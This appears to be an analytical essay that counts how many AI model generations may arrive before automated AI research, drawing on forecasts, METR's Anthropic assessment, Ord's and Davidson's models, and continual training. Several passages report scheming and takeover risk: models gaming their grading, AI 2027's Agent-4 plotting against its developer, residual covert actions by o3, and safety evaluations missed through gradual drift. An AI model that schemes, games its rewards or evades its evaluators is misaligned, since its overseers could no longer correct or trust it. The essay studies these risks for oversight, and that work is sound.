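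The best models are therefore about five months ahead of the old trend. The index rose about 27 points a year between Fable 5, which scored 162.5 in June, and Fable 5.2. Two models are weak evidence for a new rate, though METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled also suggests faster growth.

Individual releases gain much less than this might suggest, and the gains are uneven. Opus 4.7 scored one point more than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 almost two points more than Opus 4.7, and Opus 5 nearly four points more than Opus 4.8. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. Given Epoch's margins of error, we can't be confident from the index that Opus 4.7 was more capable than Opus 4.6.

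A single score also hides trade-offs. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways, and he continued to use mostly Opus 5.5.

Estimates of the rate can depend heavily on one model. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) examines Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which scored well above the company's earlier trend. Anthropic computed its own version of the index, partly from internal benchmarks, so the scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. If the trend changes at Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. The faster rates are equivalent to roughly 6 and 13 five-point steps a year, respectively.

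The blog called the jump a likely outlier, and later models' results have mostly supported that. Opus 4.7 arrived nine days after Mythos Preview and returned to the earlier trend. Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model that the public could use, scored within a point of Epoch's trend. Fable 5.2 is better evidence of faster progress, because it beat the trend on a scale that Anthropic doesn't control.

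### What the forecasters expect, and when

The earliest date comes from Forecasting AI Futures, which gave roughly even odds that AI would be able to automate all AI research before 2028. The estimate drew on a model of AI progress whose main input is the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. With a doubling every two months, the model gave August 2027, and with a doubling every month it gave about February. The odds applied only if regulation and other constraints mostly did not interfere, and the blog described interruptions as quite likely.

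OpenAI has stated an aim rather than a forecast. In September 2026 it said that it had achieved an "automated research intern" and wanted an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A company's public aim is weak evidence about when it will succeed, but it shows where the company intends to spend its money. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that agents finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Progress was uneven, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI still describes people as central to the work.

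Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, is the only one here whose warning concerns an actual end of the transition. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, his reason is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. His warning gives a window that closes in November 2029, not an expected date. If a takeover happened and was equally likely at any point in that window, it would on average come about halfway through, after about half the generations that would fit in three years.

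In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He thinks AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and would then compress a great deal of progress into a single year.

Patel, who interviews researchers for a podcast, changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 a model could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He accepts Toby Ord's point that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. But he thinks this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics, where people want understanding as well as answers. An AI company mostly wants a recipe that makes training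 cheaper or models smarter, and will use one that works even if nobody can explain why. Persistence and a talent for combining ideas from neighbouring fields may be enough to find many such recipes. For example, he says people could have invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, two years earlier from ideas that were already known.

The analogy works well for how researchers find ideas but less well for how they test them. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute. A company may need a large, expensive run to find out whether a training method still works at scale, and Anthropic has given this as a reason why faster researchers don't speed up progress in proportion.

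Patel himself had a longer forecast earlier in 2026, when he would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He has since abandoned that view, but someone who gives more weight to Ord's point, or to the cost of testing ideas, could still reasonably hold it. Governments could also deliberately delay superintelligence, as in the AI Futures Project's plan to hold it off until 2040.

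### From December 2026 to March 2028

OpenAI's date, the middle of March 2028, is about 465 days after 5 December 2026. About 18 releases would fit in that time at Anthropic's summer 2026 pace of one every 26 days, 12 at its average pace for the whole year, and 9 at OpenAI's pace of one every 51 days. On Epoch's old trend of 14 points a year, the index would rise by about 18 points, or roughly 4 steps of five points. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5, which press reports treated as consecutive new base models, came out 420 days apart, and at that interval 1 more would fit.

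The estimate of four steps assumes that capability climbs at the old rate from today's unusually high level. If the top score instead returns to the old trend line, it will be about 187 in March 2028, which is 13 points above Fable 5.2, or fewer than three steps. If the pace since June continues, the top score will rise 35 points, or seven steps.

The estimate for base models is the least certain. GPT-5.5 may not have been the first new base since GPT-4.5. Astra, which very probably has a new base, followed GPT-5.5 by 133 days. At that pace, three or four more new bases would arrive by March 2028.

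When intervals are as long as 420 days, the count also depends on how much of the current interval has passed. If the last generation arrived *e* days ago, the number still to come is the whole part of (T + e) / Δ. Astra was 93 days old on 5 December, which gives (465 + 93) / 420 = 1.3, so the count is still one. If Astra had been 400 days old, two generations would have fit before the same deadline.

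The other dates give the following counts, rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Event | Days from 5 December 2026 | Releases, one per 26 days | Releases, one per 51 days | Steps of five index points, at 14 a year | New base models, one per 420 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI able to automate all AI research before 2028 (Forecasting AI Futures, roughly even odds) | 392 | 15 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Automated AI researcher by March 2028 (OpenAI's aim) | 465 | 18 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
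| End of Christiano's three-year window, November 2029 | about 1,075 | 41 | 21 | 8 | 3 |
| Superintelligence by 2030 (Patel) | 1,123 | 43 | 22 | 9 | 3 |
| Superintelligence in eight years (one reading of Patel's earlier view) | 2,922 | 112 | 57 | 22 | 7 |

The answer depends at least as much on what counts as a generation as on which forecast is used. The number of generations is T / Δ, so halving the interval has the same effect as doubling the time. The latest forecast here is about 7 times as far away as the earliest, while the longest interval is 16 times the shortest. Someone who expects an automated researcher in 2028 and counts releases at Anthropic's summer pace gets 18 generations. Someone who expects superintelligence in eight years and counts base models gets only 7, despite allowing six times as long.

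Better forecasting wouldn't remove this difference, because the two people are counting different events. The number of base models is the better guide if hidden aims come mostly from pretraining, and the larger numbers are better if hidden aims come mostly from post-training, but nobody has shown which is the case. So a claim such as "each generation carries a 1% risk" means little unless the person making it says what counts as a generation.

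### Why an automated researcher would not end the count

OpenAI's date is the most precise in the table, but it is for an automated researcher, not the end of the transition. An automated researcher could meet the capability half of Clymer's test for a handoff and still be scheming. Even if it were trustworthy, the generations it built would count toward the total until something made them safe.

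The companies' descriptions fit this reading. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people, might increase the risk of humans losing control. It also says that securing and monitoring the systems would matter more once they could do this. OpenAI writes that people will have to solve new technical and governance problems to maintain oversight as research speeds up. It adds that its reporting doesn't mean it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement.

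Something similar has already happened with artificial general intelligence, a vaguer milestone. By 6 September 2026, according to Mint, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had responded to Astra by declaring that it had arrived. That day OpenAI's chief scientist called for "extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns". OpenAI released more models later that month and again in November.

The 465-day count therefore covers only the generations before AI takes over the research, and later ones have to be added. Suppose the automated researcher arrives in March 2028 and superintelligence at the start of 2030. The 658 days in between would hold about 25 more releases at 26 days each. On Epoch's old trend, they would also bring 25 index points, slightly less than the distance from o3 in April 2025 to Fable 5.2. A rise that small probably wouldn't take AI from matching the best researchers in one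 field to matching the best experts in all of them. Patel doesn't expect the old pace to last that long, and his date depends on its ending sooner. The date therefore implies that the steps after automation will be larger than the table assumes, or will come much faster.

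## How does automated AI research change the count?

Automated AI research would reduce the number of generations left if it increased the gain per generation, but not if it only shortened the time between generations. Suppose a company finishes a generation every 100 days and, at its present gain per generation, needs ten more to reach the capability at which the count ends. That takes 1,000 days. If automation halves the interval without changing the gain, the company still needs ten generations but finishes them in 500 days. If automation instead doubles the gain and leaves the interval at 100 days, the company also takes 500 days but needs only five generations.

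If the end point is a fixed date instead, shorter intervals between generations raise the count. Larger gains per generation don't change the count, but they make each generation go further beyond anything people have tested.

If capability is rising twice as fast, model generations may be bringing larger improvements or arriving more often. Most of the public evidence on automated research covers only the overall rate of progress, so it does not show which is happening.

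### How long it takes to go around the loop

Recent models of AI improving AI often use a differential equation borrowed from economics. If A is capability, then

dA/dt = kAʳ,

so the speed of progress depends on how capable the AI already is. With r = 1, capability grows exponentially. With r above 1, the curve becomes vertical at some finite time, which means that the model gives infinite capability on a particular date. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Hardly anyone who uses such models expects it to happen literally, but in this equation any growth faster than exponential leads to one.

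Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, argues that this result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. In practice an AI system helps to build a better one, the company trains it, and only then can the better system start to help. So Ord uses steps. If Aₙ is capability after n times around the loop, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ),

where f(Aₙ) is the gain that a system of capability Aₙ produces in one loop. He then adds the time each loop takes. The generation time, Tₙ, is the length of the nth loop, and that loop ends at

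tₙ = T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ.

Each loop adds a finite amount, so capability can grow without limit before a given date only if infinitely many loops finish by then. If every loop takes 100 days, only ten fit into 1,000 days. Capability after those ten may be enormous if f grows quickly, but it is still finite. The loops therefore have to keep getting shorter, quickly enough that the sum of all the Tₙ converges, meaning that it stays below some fixed total no matter how many terms are added. Ord calls this the Zeno condition because it lets infinitely many steps fit into a finite time.

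Loops of 100, 50, 25 days and so on meet the condition, because they never add up to more than 200 days. Loops of 100, 50, 33, 25 days and so on, where the nth takes 100/n days, also shrink toward zero but don't meet it, because their sum grows without limit.

In Ord's model, the gain per loop has little effect on whether a singularity occurs. Capability must eventually pass every level, but it can do so even if each loop adds less than the one before, for example 1, then 1/2, then 1/3. The loops must also shorten fast enough, and if they don't, even enormous gains per loop can't produce a singularity.

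In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described what might happen if AI systems took over making computers faster. Suppose they need two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. Ord likes the example as an illustration but doesn't think it's practical, because each round of faster chips has needed more labour and money than the last, and factories can't produce new chips arbitrarily quickly.

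### A worked example, with and without a floor

Suppose the first loop takes 100 days and each later loop takes 10% less time than the one before. The nth loop then takes 100 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ days, and the first n loops take a total of 1,000 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) days. Four loops take 344 days and twelve take 718. The total can never exceed 1,000 days, so infinitely many loops would finish in under three years. If no loop can take less than 20 days, the shortening stops after the 16th loop, on about day 815, and the number of loops in any fixed period stays finite.

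| Time from the start | Every loop takes 100 days | Each loop 10% shorter | Each loop 10% shorter, but never under 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Two years | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Three years | 10 | no limit | 30 |
| Four years | 14 | no limit | 48 |

Shortening the loops this way makes little difference at first. In the 465 days before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, a company would complete five loops instead of four. The floor has no effect for the first two years, but after that it almost entirely determines the count.

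The Zeno condition concerns what happens after infinitely many loops, however, so it is not a test of how dangerous the next few years are. Loops of 100/n days fail the condition, yet 21 of them would fit into the first year and about 830 into the first two. A series of loops that meets the condition could include only four generations in the first year. Ord similarly argues that, without strong assumptions about how the trend continues, data from a limited period can't establish whether growth is heading for a singularity.

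He thinks the generation time probably has a floor. Some improvement loops take decades, such as designing a successor to the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Improving pretraining takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that feeds a model its instructions and tools, in seconds, but the scaffold is a small part of what makes AI good at research. Redesigning it repeatedly would probably soon stop helping if the model stayed the same.

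Once the loop reaches its minimum length, growth depends on the gain per loop. If each loop adds a fixed amount, capability rises in a straight line. If each loop adds a fixed proportion, capability grows exponentially, which Ord finds quite plausible. In that case, progress would begin as an exponential at the speed of human research, accelerate as AI shortened the loop, and settle into a much faster exponential at the minimum loop length. It would later level off as AI approached some limit on capability. In the worked example, the faster exponential would have five times the original growth rate, with about 18 generations a year instead of three or four.

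That could still be far too fast for people to manage. Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up would produce as much progress each year as humans alone would make in a decade.

Ord also warns against using the doubling time of capability as a substitute for the generation time. If each generation multiplies capability by a larger factor than the last, the doubling time falls toward zero even though the generation time stays the same. There would then be few generations, each far more capable than its predecessor. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Those figures would help distinguish more frequent generations from larger capability gains per generation.

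### Retraining from scratch

The training run is an obvious candidate for the floor. Tom Davidson examined it in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he describes as rough. He defines a software intelligence explosion as a period after AI has fully automated AI research in which software improves faster and faster. He considers the objection that new ideas don't help much until a company has trained a new model using them, which took about three months at the time.

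Davidson's best guess is that, ignoring retraining, software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, the company has to speed up both finding better algorithms and training the next model. It can halve the training time by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computing power, instead of a smarter model with the same amount. So the pace doubles after about six doublings instead of five.

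Retraining adds only a small delay in most cases. If the pace of progress doubles smoothly with every five doublings of software, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the last, and the whole infinite series takes 7.7 times as long as the first doubling. If retraining raises the five doublings to six, each takes about 11% less time than the last, and the series takes 9.2 times as long as the first. The total is nearly a fifth longer, which agrees with Davidson's estimate of about 20%. Retraining matters more if progress would have been explosive without it. If the pace would have doubled with every doubling of software and retraining raises that to every two, the total time grows by about 70%.

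This analysis assumes that a company can keep shortening training runs by splitting the work across more chips. If it can't, Davidson says, retraining could slow progress much more. He also treats research and training as happening one after the other, which overstates the delay, since researchers keep working while a model trains.

Davidson's other analysis, a pair of spreadsheets, gives a much longer delay from retraining. It starts just after a company has trained an AI that can fully automate AI research. That training run took 100 days and used 10²⁹ arithmetic operations. At this point, algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in 2025. In the version with retraining, half of the computing power goes to finding better algorithms and half to continually retraining the AI. In the version without it, all the computing power goes to research and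 every improvement takes effect at once. Davidson measured how many months each version takes to reach infinite capability, though he assumes real progress would hit some limit sooner.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
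| 2 | 3 | 10 | not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. The two analyses differ because training runs in the spreadsheets are still long when automation arrives, whereas in the simpler calculation companies have already been shortening them as research gradually sped up. The more suddenly automation arrives, the more retraining should slow the explosion.

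Davidson concludes that an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months, but he allows two exceptions. Companies might already have cut training runs to a month or less by the time they automate research. They might also get large gains without a new pretraining run, from fine-tuning, better tools, or ways to run the same model with less compute. He didn't model these gains and thinks they might make progress very fast.

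The exception for gains without pretraining could further widen the gap between the different ways of counting generations. A company could release several models in quick succession, each better at research than the last, all built on the same base model. Someone counting base models would then record no new generations, even though the field would be progressing faster than ever before.

Training times probably can't keep falling forever. Discussing similar work by Davidson and Daniel Eth, Ord expects the time to design and train the next generation to reach some limit, which would end the acceleration early. He notes that Davidson and Eth don't suggest otherwise. Many shorter generations could still come before that limit. A company can also use an efficiency gain either to train a smarter model in the same time, and so need fewer generations to reach a given capability, or to train the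 next model sooner and fit more generations into the year.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* is the best evidence that the loop has already sped up. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. METR's staff worked from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether capabilities were growing faster, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, records of code output and spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

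The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement has a wider range, 1.3 to 3, because it accounts for more than the statistical uncertainty in one index.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos avanzan al doble de velocidad que antes* (2026) reports that METR put AI's share of the acceleration at around 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If the causes add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without it Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate instead of 1.9. METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

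Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls, estimating that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave these estimates very little weight because people had answered without much thought and because speeding up employees doesn't speed up the whole company to the same degree. Anthropic also reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code as before. Kwa (2026), writing for METR in July, inferred from this that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, but some colleagues disagreed.

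The index could also mislead because it mostly measures tasks with answers that are easy to verify. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look faster by comparison. But METR noted that automating more of the research could speed progress up further, and METR's figure would then soon be too low.

An acceleration of this size doesn't by itself show that AI is improving AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. People could presumably cause another such acceleration by inventing a new training method. METR's case that the cause is different this time depends on what it saw inside Anthropic, most of which outsiders can't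 see.

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. His concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

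There are some reasons to trust METR's assessment. METR accepts access and usage credits from AI companies but no payment for its evaluations. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also criticised Anthropic, concluding that the company's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so they were probably not just seeing what they hoped to see. Team members still disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

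Anthropic's staff said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. McCandlish said in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

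### Three models in four months

METR's assessment also gives a rare view of model generations that don't appear in any list of releases. The Indian Express reports that three unreleased models have finished training, codenamed Model 2 (July), Model 3 (August or September) and Model 4 (September or October). Four days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which may be one of the three.

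The models finished training a month or two apart, about as often as Anthropic releases a new Opus. The generation time may be much longer than that gap, because training runs can overlap. Suppose four teams each take 120 days to design and train a model, and they start 30 days apart. The company finishes a model every 30 days, but using an idea from one model to produce a better model still takes 120 days. If Anthropic's runs overlapped, Model 3 may have finished too late to contribute much to Model 4.

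The gap between completions is the right interval for counting models that might have hidden aims, but the 120 days matter for measuring the speed of the feedback loop, or how many times one model could have influenced the next. When runs overlap, the number of models grows faster than the number of these opportunities for influence. It is also unclear whether the three models each had a new base or shared one.

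### How much research OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, twice the share in March. It cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the rise may not reflect better models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). Such a change could have raised or lowered the completion rate, because researchers who have learned what agents are good at will get better results, while those who trust agents more may give them harder work.

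Use of the agents has grown faster than their success. In October each researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour working days per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers suggest that researchers find the agents more than marginally useful, though they might give up less if the choice were real.

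The agents are better at some tasks than others, which affects the length of a loop. Between August and October, they succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reported. They succeeded at just 29% of tasks that involved creating environments for training and testing models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

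A loop can't be shorter than the parts that agents don't speed up. Suppose it consists of 60 days of research followed by a 40-day training run. If agents make all the research ten times as fast, the loop shrinks from 100 days to 46. If they speed up only half of the research, it takes 73. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI recognised in September that work that is hard to automate could take up a growing share of researchers' time and hold progress back. Limited computing power could also hold progress back as other obstacles disappear.

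People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was human but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people. A few recollections about two models are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that AI may be starting to contribute ideas as well as labour.

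OpenAI's use of agents has had a smaller measured effect than Anthropic's. iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch's index. Epoch's own figure for leading models is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is therefore about 17% faster, compared with 90% at Anthropic. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI's figure covers one company while Epoch's covers the best models from any company, and the two periods overlap. METR also measured Anthropic against its own earlier pace, which may have been slow. Even so, OpenAI's figures suggest that a company can give agents a great deal of work without doubling its pace.

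### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Ramez Naam, who argues that AI manages much shorter tasks on messy real work than benchmarks suggest, thinks the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. A simple calculation helps to compare this with the measured accelerations. Suppose each advance made by people helps AI to find g further advances of the same size, each of those helps it to find g more, and so on. If g is less than 1, the total is

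1 + g + g² + … = 1 / (1 − g).

If g is below 1, AI speeds up progress, but progress still depends on people and would die out if they stopped working on it. The loop can sustain itself only if g is at least 1.

If "5 to 10 times too weak" means that g is between 0.1 and 0.2, AI should speed up progress by 11% to 25%. OpenAI's 17% is within that range and, if AI caused all of it, gives a g of about 0.15. METR's central figures imply that AI alone made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast, which gives a g of about 0.4. METR's wider range, with the same 80% share for AI, gives a g of about 0.2 to 0.6. So Naam could be right about OpenAI and too pessimistic about Anthropic, or the true figure for Anthropic could be near the bottom of METR's range. He may also define the strength of the loop differently, in which case the figures are not directly comparable.

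On any of these estimates the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, but AI could still speed up progress greatly before it does. The speed-up rises slowly while g is small and steeply as g approaches 1. When g is 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. At 0.8 it is five times as fast, and at 0.9 ten times, which is Ord's case of a decade's progress in a year. Measured accelerations may also understate g, because improvements made in the past few months have not yet led to all the further improvements they will produce.

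Whether g will rise that far depends partly on whether AI can do the work that people still do best. In a test in July and August 2026, reviewers rejected research papers written by AI, which is some evidence that AI still struggled to take a project from the idea to a convincing result. But the test predates the release of GPT-6 Astra. A company also needs a change that works rather than a publishable paper, and its staff can discard many failures to find one.

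A self-sustaining loop can still grow slowly if each turn takes a long time. Suppose g reaches 1.2, so each turn produces 20% more advances than the last. If a turn takes 100 days, ten turns fit into 1,000 days, and AI ends up producing about six times as many advances per turn as at the start. If a turn takes 20 days, 50 turns fit and the increase is about 9,000-fold, although shortages of computing power or new ideas would presumably slow growth long before then.

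## Does continual training make generations the wrong unit?

Even a 20-day loop has a beginning and an end. A developer could instead train a model continually, updating its weights while people use it rather than in occasional separate training runs. If continual training became normal, the best model might change every day, and nobody could say when one generation ended and the next began.

### How continual training works

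*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) sets out the order developers have mostly followed, which is to train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then deploy it. Because the weights are frozen, the model doesn't learn from its conversations, and users get the same model that evaluators tested. The developer may collect users' reactions and train a new version on them, but that version is trained separately and has its own tests. With continual training, users' reactions change the weights while the model is in service, so six months after launch people are using a model that the launch tests didn't cover.

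Giving a model a memory is different. When Claude seems to remember something about a user, it has looked up a note in a separate database, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains, and its weights are the same as before. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, cover both cases with one expression. They write the probability of each possible output as

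p(output | z, x),

where x is the input and z is the system's internal state, including its weights and anything it has stored. In a frozen system without memory, z never changes, so a given question has the same distribution of answers for every user on every day. A conversation changes z until the session ends. A memory file changes it for longer, and continual training changes the weights themselves. A developer can delete a harmful note, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful lesson from the weights.

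Even with frozen weights, a system with a large memory can behave differently months after its tests. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that memory files will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027, so part of the problem may arrive even if companies don't change how they train models.

The main technical obstacle to continual training is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier. A model's skills and its safety training are stored in the same weights, so teaching it new skills could undo some of its safety training. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old data with the new. They can also leave the base model unchanged and train a small set of extra weights, but this works only for small changes.

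### What developers actually do

The clearest deployed example is Composer, the coding model from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor updates the model as often as every five hours. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, runs its test suites on the result, and deploys it if nothing has become significantly worse. Because the cycle is short, the training data come from almost the same model that Cursor is training, which makes the process easier to control. In a trial with Composer 1.5, the model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

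Cursor's approach is somewhere between continual training and very frequent fine-tuning. Each update still has a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and a test, unlike in a system that learns from every conversation as it happens. But at one update every five hours, Cursor would go through about 2,230 versions by March 2028, OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. OpenAI would make nine releases in the same period at its recent pace.

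Composer isn't a frontier model, and it still needs a base model. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on the published weights of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still far off by AI standards. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* found no frontier model that could learn continually by updating its weights. Some people at AI companies were more optimistic. Transformer reported that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Google had already published a design in which a small memory module updates its own weights while the main model stays frozen. Much of this evidence is now nearly a year old, and companies disclose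 little about how often they update their models, particularly those they keep for internal use.

OpenAI may have already done something similar, but more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that the GPT-5 series used the same GPT-4o base as o1 and o3, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If so, these separate releases were stages in the further training of one base model.

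### Counting the agents of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems are named Agent-1 to Agent-5. Their training doesn't divide neatly into the five generations that the numbering suggests. *AI 2027* calls it "a bit of a misnomer" to say that OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1, because the company keeps updating and partly retraining it. Agent-2, in January 2027, is designed never to finish training. Every day it gets new weights, trained on data that the previous day's version produced.

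In March, OpenBrain makes Agent-3, whose new architecture lets it reason in long strings of numbers instead of words. By June, computing power is scarce, and the company chooses near-continuous reinforcement learning over new giant training runs. Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and becomes a different system through further training. In the ending where OpenBrain carries on despite warning signs, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 by working out how its own network operates and rewriting much of it as readable code.

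| Definition of a generation | Number from Agent-1 to Agent-5 | Why the count is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Named system | 5 | The public gets full versions of only two, Agent-1 and Agent-5, plus two cheaper "mini" models |
| New base model | 2 to 4 | Agent-2 may or may not have its own base, Agents 3 and 4 share a pretraining setup, and Agent-5 is a rewrite |
| Completed training run | 1, or about 300 | Only Agent-1 "finishes"; daily updates from January to November 2027 would give about 300 |
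| Doubling of AI's boost to research speed | About 5 by Agent-4 | The choice of a doubling is arbitrary |
| Turn of the loop in which AI builds better AI | 4, or about 300 | Each agent helps to build the next, but Agent-2 also helps to train itself every day |

Some of the biggest changes happen without a new model name. In AI 2027, AI multiplies the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 4 when Agent-3 appears in March and by 25 in August, when Agent-3 is still the company's best system. The move to Agent-4 in September only doubles the multiplier, to 50. Someone who assessed OpenBrain once for each named agent would have missed the sixfold increase between March and August.

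The model names also don't show when the motives changed. In AI 2027, Agent-3 tries to look good to its developers but isn't plotting against them, while Agent-4 is. AI 2027 describes no single event that causes this change. Training rewards success more than honesty, and the goals shift gradually until the copies of Agent-4 are collectively working against the company. A list of generations would record Agent-4 as the one that went wrong, but anyone testing the model on a particular day would have found it almost identical to the previous day's. The story isn't evidence that this will happen, but it allows for the change to happen during a training run rather than between runs.

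### Where the unit fails

Gradual change is hard to catch if evaluators compare each version with the one before. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant that learns from whether users are satisfied. Many users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons, so over thousands of conversations it learns to refuse less, without anyone attacking it. Suppose its refusal rate for dangerous requests falls by 0.1 percentage points a day and the developer tolerates a daily change of up to 0.5 points. Every update passes, and after 300 days the rate is 30 points lower. If evaluators instead compared each version with the last one that had a full evaluation, the change would exceed the limit within a week.

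Even that comparison needs many trials if the behaviour is rare. After OpenAI's training against covert action, o3 and o4-mini acted covertly at rates of 0.4% and 0.3%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between two such rates at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator would need about 55,000 trials of each version, which would be hard to run in five hours.

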